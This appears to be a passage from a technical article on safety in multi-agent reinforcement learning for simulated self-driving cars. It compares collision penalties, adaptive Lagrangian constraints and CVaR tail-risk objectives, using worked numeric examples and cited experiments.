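If traffic had caused the whole dip, the right response would be to leave the reward unchanged and report results by traffic level. When crashes are the problem, the simplest change is to increase the penalty for them.

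An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares two policies under a safety cost limit of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Training that maximizes only return would select the first, which exceeds the limit. If each unit of cost carries a penalty $\lambda$, the policies score $90-12\lambda$ and $70-5\lambda$, so the second scores higher once $\lambda$ exceeds $20/7$, or about 2.9.

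A third policy with a return of 78 and a cost of 8 would be the best one within the limit, but no value of $\lambda$ would give it the highest score, because the first policy scores higher when $\lambda$ is below 3 and the second scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 2.7.

There is some evidence that heavier penalties make driving safer. In the Tartu self-play experiments, pairs of cars that both had very low collision weights had far more than their share of collisions.

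A penalty can stop agents from moving. In *IMAGINE*, Leite, Conceição and Grilo (2026) trained simulated drones to explore unknown buildings together. When they added a penalty of 3 for each collision, the drones learned to stay still.

The exploration reward is the newly discovered area divided by the most that could be discovered in one time step. If this reward has a weight of 1 and each collision has a penalty of 3, one collision cancels three steps of perfect exploration. An untrained drone might discover 0.05 units per step and hit something every 20 steps. It would then earn 1 point and lose 3 per collision, while a stationary drone would earn zero. At that rate of discovery, moving scores higher than staying still only if the drone averages more than 60 steps between collisions, and it can't learn to avoid collisions while staying still.

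Ending the episode at the first collision didn't help either, since fixed-length episodes gave results five times as good. Rewarding only newly discovered area, instead of the total discovered so far, did get the drones moving. But that reward no longer included a collision term, so the result isn't evidence that the drones collided less.

The same remedy may also help when cars stop on a ramp. An experimenter who raises the collision penalty should do so gradually, as Knox and colleagues suggest, and check how many trips go unfinished.

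### Limits on the event rate

Ramirez and colleagues prefer a constraint, which fixes the permitted level of crashes and leaves the penalty to the training program. If $J_C$ is the expected cost and $d$ the limit, the usual method adjusts the penalty weight after each update, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) writes it:

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(0,\ \lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

The weight rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, and the step size $\eta$ sets how fast. With a cost of 1 per crash, $J_C$ is the crash rate. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this to each agent separately, so low costs for most agents can't offset a high cost for one. It counts the time steps in which two agents are too close, so one long contact can add more cost than several brief ones.

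The adjustment is erratic when crashes are rare. Suppose the limit is one crash per 1,000 car-episodes, $\eta$ is 1,000, and each update uses 800 car-episodes. A policy exactly at the limit has no crashes in 45% of updates, and each of those updates lowers the weight by 1. An update with two crashes raises it by 1.5. Using a longer record of crashes makes the weight steadier but slower to rise when the driving gets worse.

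*Safety-Contract Graph Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Network Security Response* (Silva, 2026) provides strong evidence for constraints. Five agents defended a simulated network and could take machines offline to restore them, with a budget of 50 such actions per episode. Without a constraint, they averaged 355 of these actions and exceeded the budget in every episode. With one, they averaged 15.5 and exceeded the budget in 0.3% of episodes. The constrained system also included a fallback for agents that had used up their budget, so the adjusted penalty may not explain all of the improvement.

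Teng and colleagues got much worse results from the standard method, an automatically adjusted penalty. In light traffic, their own method, CARGO, had crashes in 2.0% of episodes, and in 7.7% without its safety mechanism. Replacing that mechanism with the penalty raised the rate to 22.7%, which was worse than using no constraint. The penalty limited a combined measure of collisions and close approaches, which doesn't directly cap the crash rate. The team may also have tuned the penalty less carefully than CARGO.

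A limit on average cost also allows occasional safety violations. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an agent can break a safety rule at some steps and still keep its total cost within the limit. Hou, Chen and Rui (2026) make the same point about whole episodes in *BCPPO*. If 95% of episodes have zero cost and the other 5% have a cost of 100 each, the average is only 5.

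An average can stay within a budget even when some episodes exceed it. A more elaborate version of Silva's system averaged 48.2 restorations, just within the budget of 50, but exceeded the budget in 13.8% of episodes. This problem matters more when some crashes are much worse than others, and less when every event counts as 1, because the average is then the event rate that the experimenter wants to limit.

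### Training on the worst cases

A tail-risk objective replaces the expected return with its CVaR, the average return over a chosen fraction of the worst episodes, so the agents learn to improve those episodes. Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained simulated walking robots with this objective and then disturbed their movements. These robots generally coped better than robots trained on the average return. The fraction that worked best differed from task to task. Each robot learned alone, so the experiments did not test multi-agent training.

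The main drawback is that it takes a lot of data. If only the worst 5% of episodes count, the other 95% contribute nothing to a simple version of the update. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) presents a method that also learns from the other episodes. The method found policies with high returns and low risk where other methods sometimes failed.

Another difficulty is that CVaR depends on the return of the whole episode, so a program can't compute it step by step as it can an ordinary expected return. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) gets around this by adding a variable to the state and redistributing the reward over the steps.

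There is less evidence for several agents. Silva gave extra weight to the worst episodes when training the more elaborate system, but that system exceeded its budget far more often than the simpler constrained one. The two systems differ in several other ways, so the comparison doesn't show whether the extra weight helped or hurt. When the agents are cars, the worst episodes may mostly be those with the heaviest traffic, which the cars can't control. Comparing each episode's return with what was achievable for the same vehicle arrivals should reduce that problem.

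When crashes are similar in severity, the best choice is probably to limit each car's collision rate and also check for unfinished trips. A tail-risk objective makes more sense when severity varies widely and the simulator can produce plenty of bad episodes.

None of the three changes would necessarily alter car 5's behaviour in the invented run, because car 5 never crashes. A heavier penalty or a limit on each car's own collisions would push cars 6 and 7 to keep a larger gap, while car 5 could go on cutting in. The reward has to penalise car 5 for collisions it causes between other cars. *SafeDiSTL* divides the penalty for a joint violation among the agents and time steps. CARGO estimates how much avoidable risk each car creates and requires larger corrections from cars that create more. When Teng and colleagues spread responsibility evenly instead, successful merges in dense traffic fell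 from 31% to 13% and average speed fell from 22 to 14 metres per second, while crashes rose from 4.7% to 6.7%.
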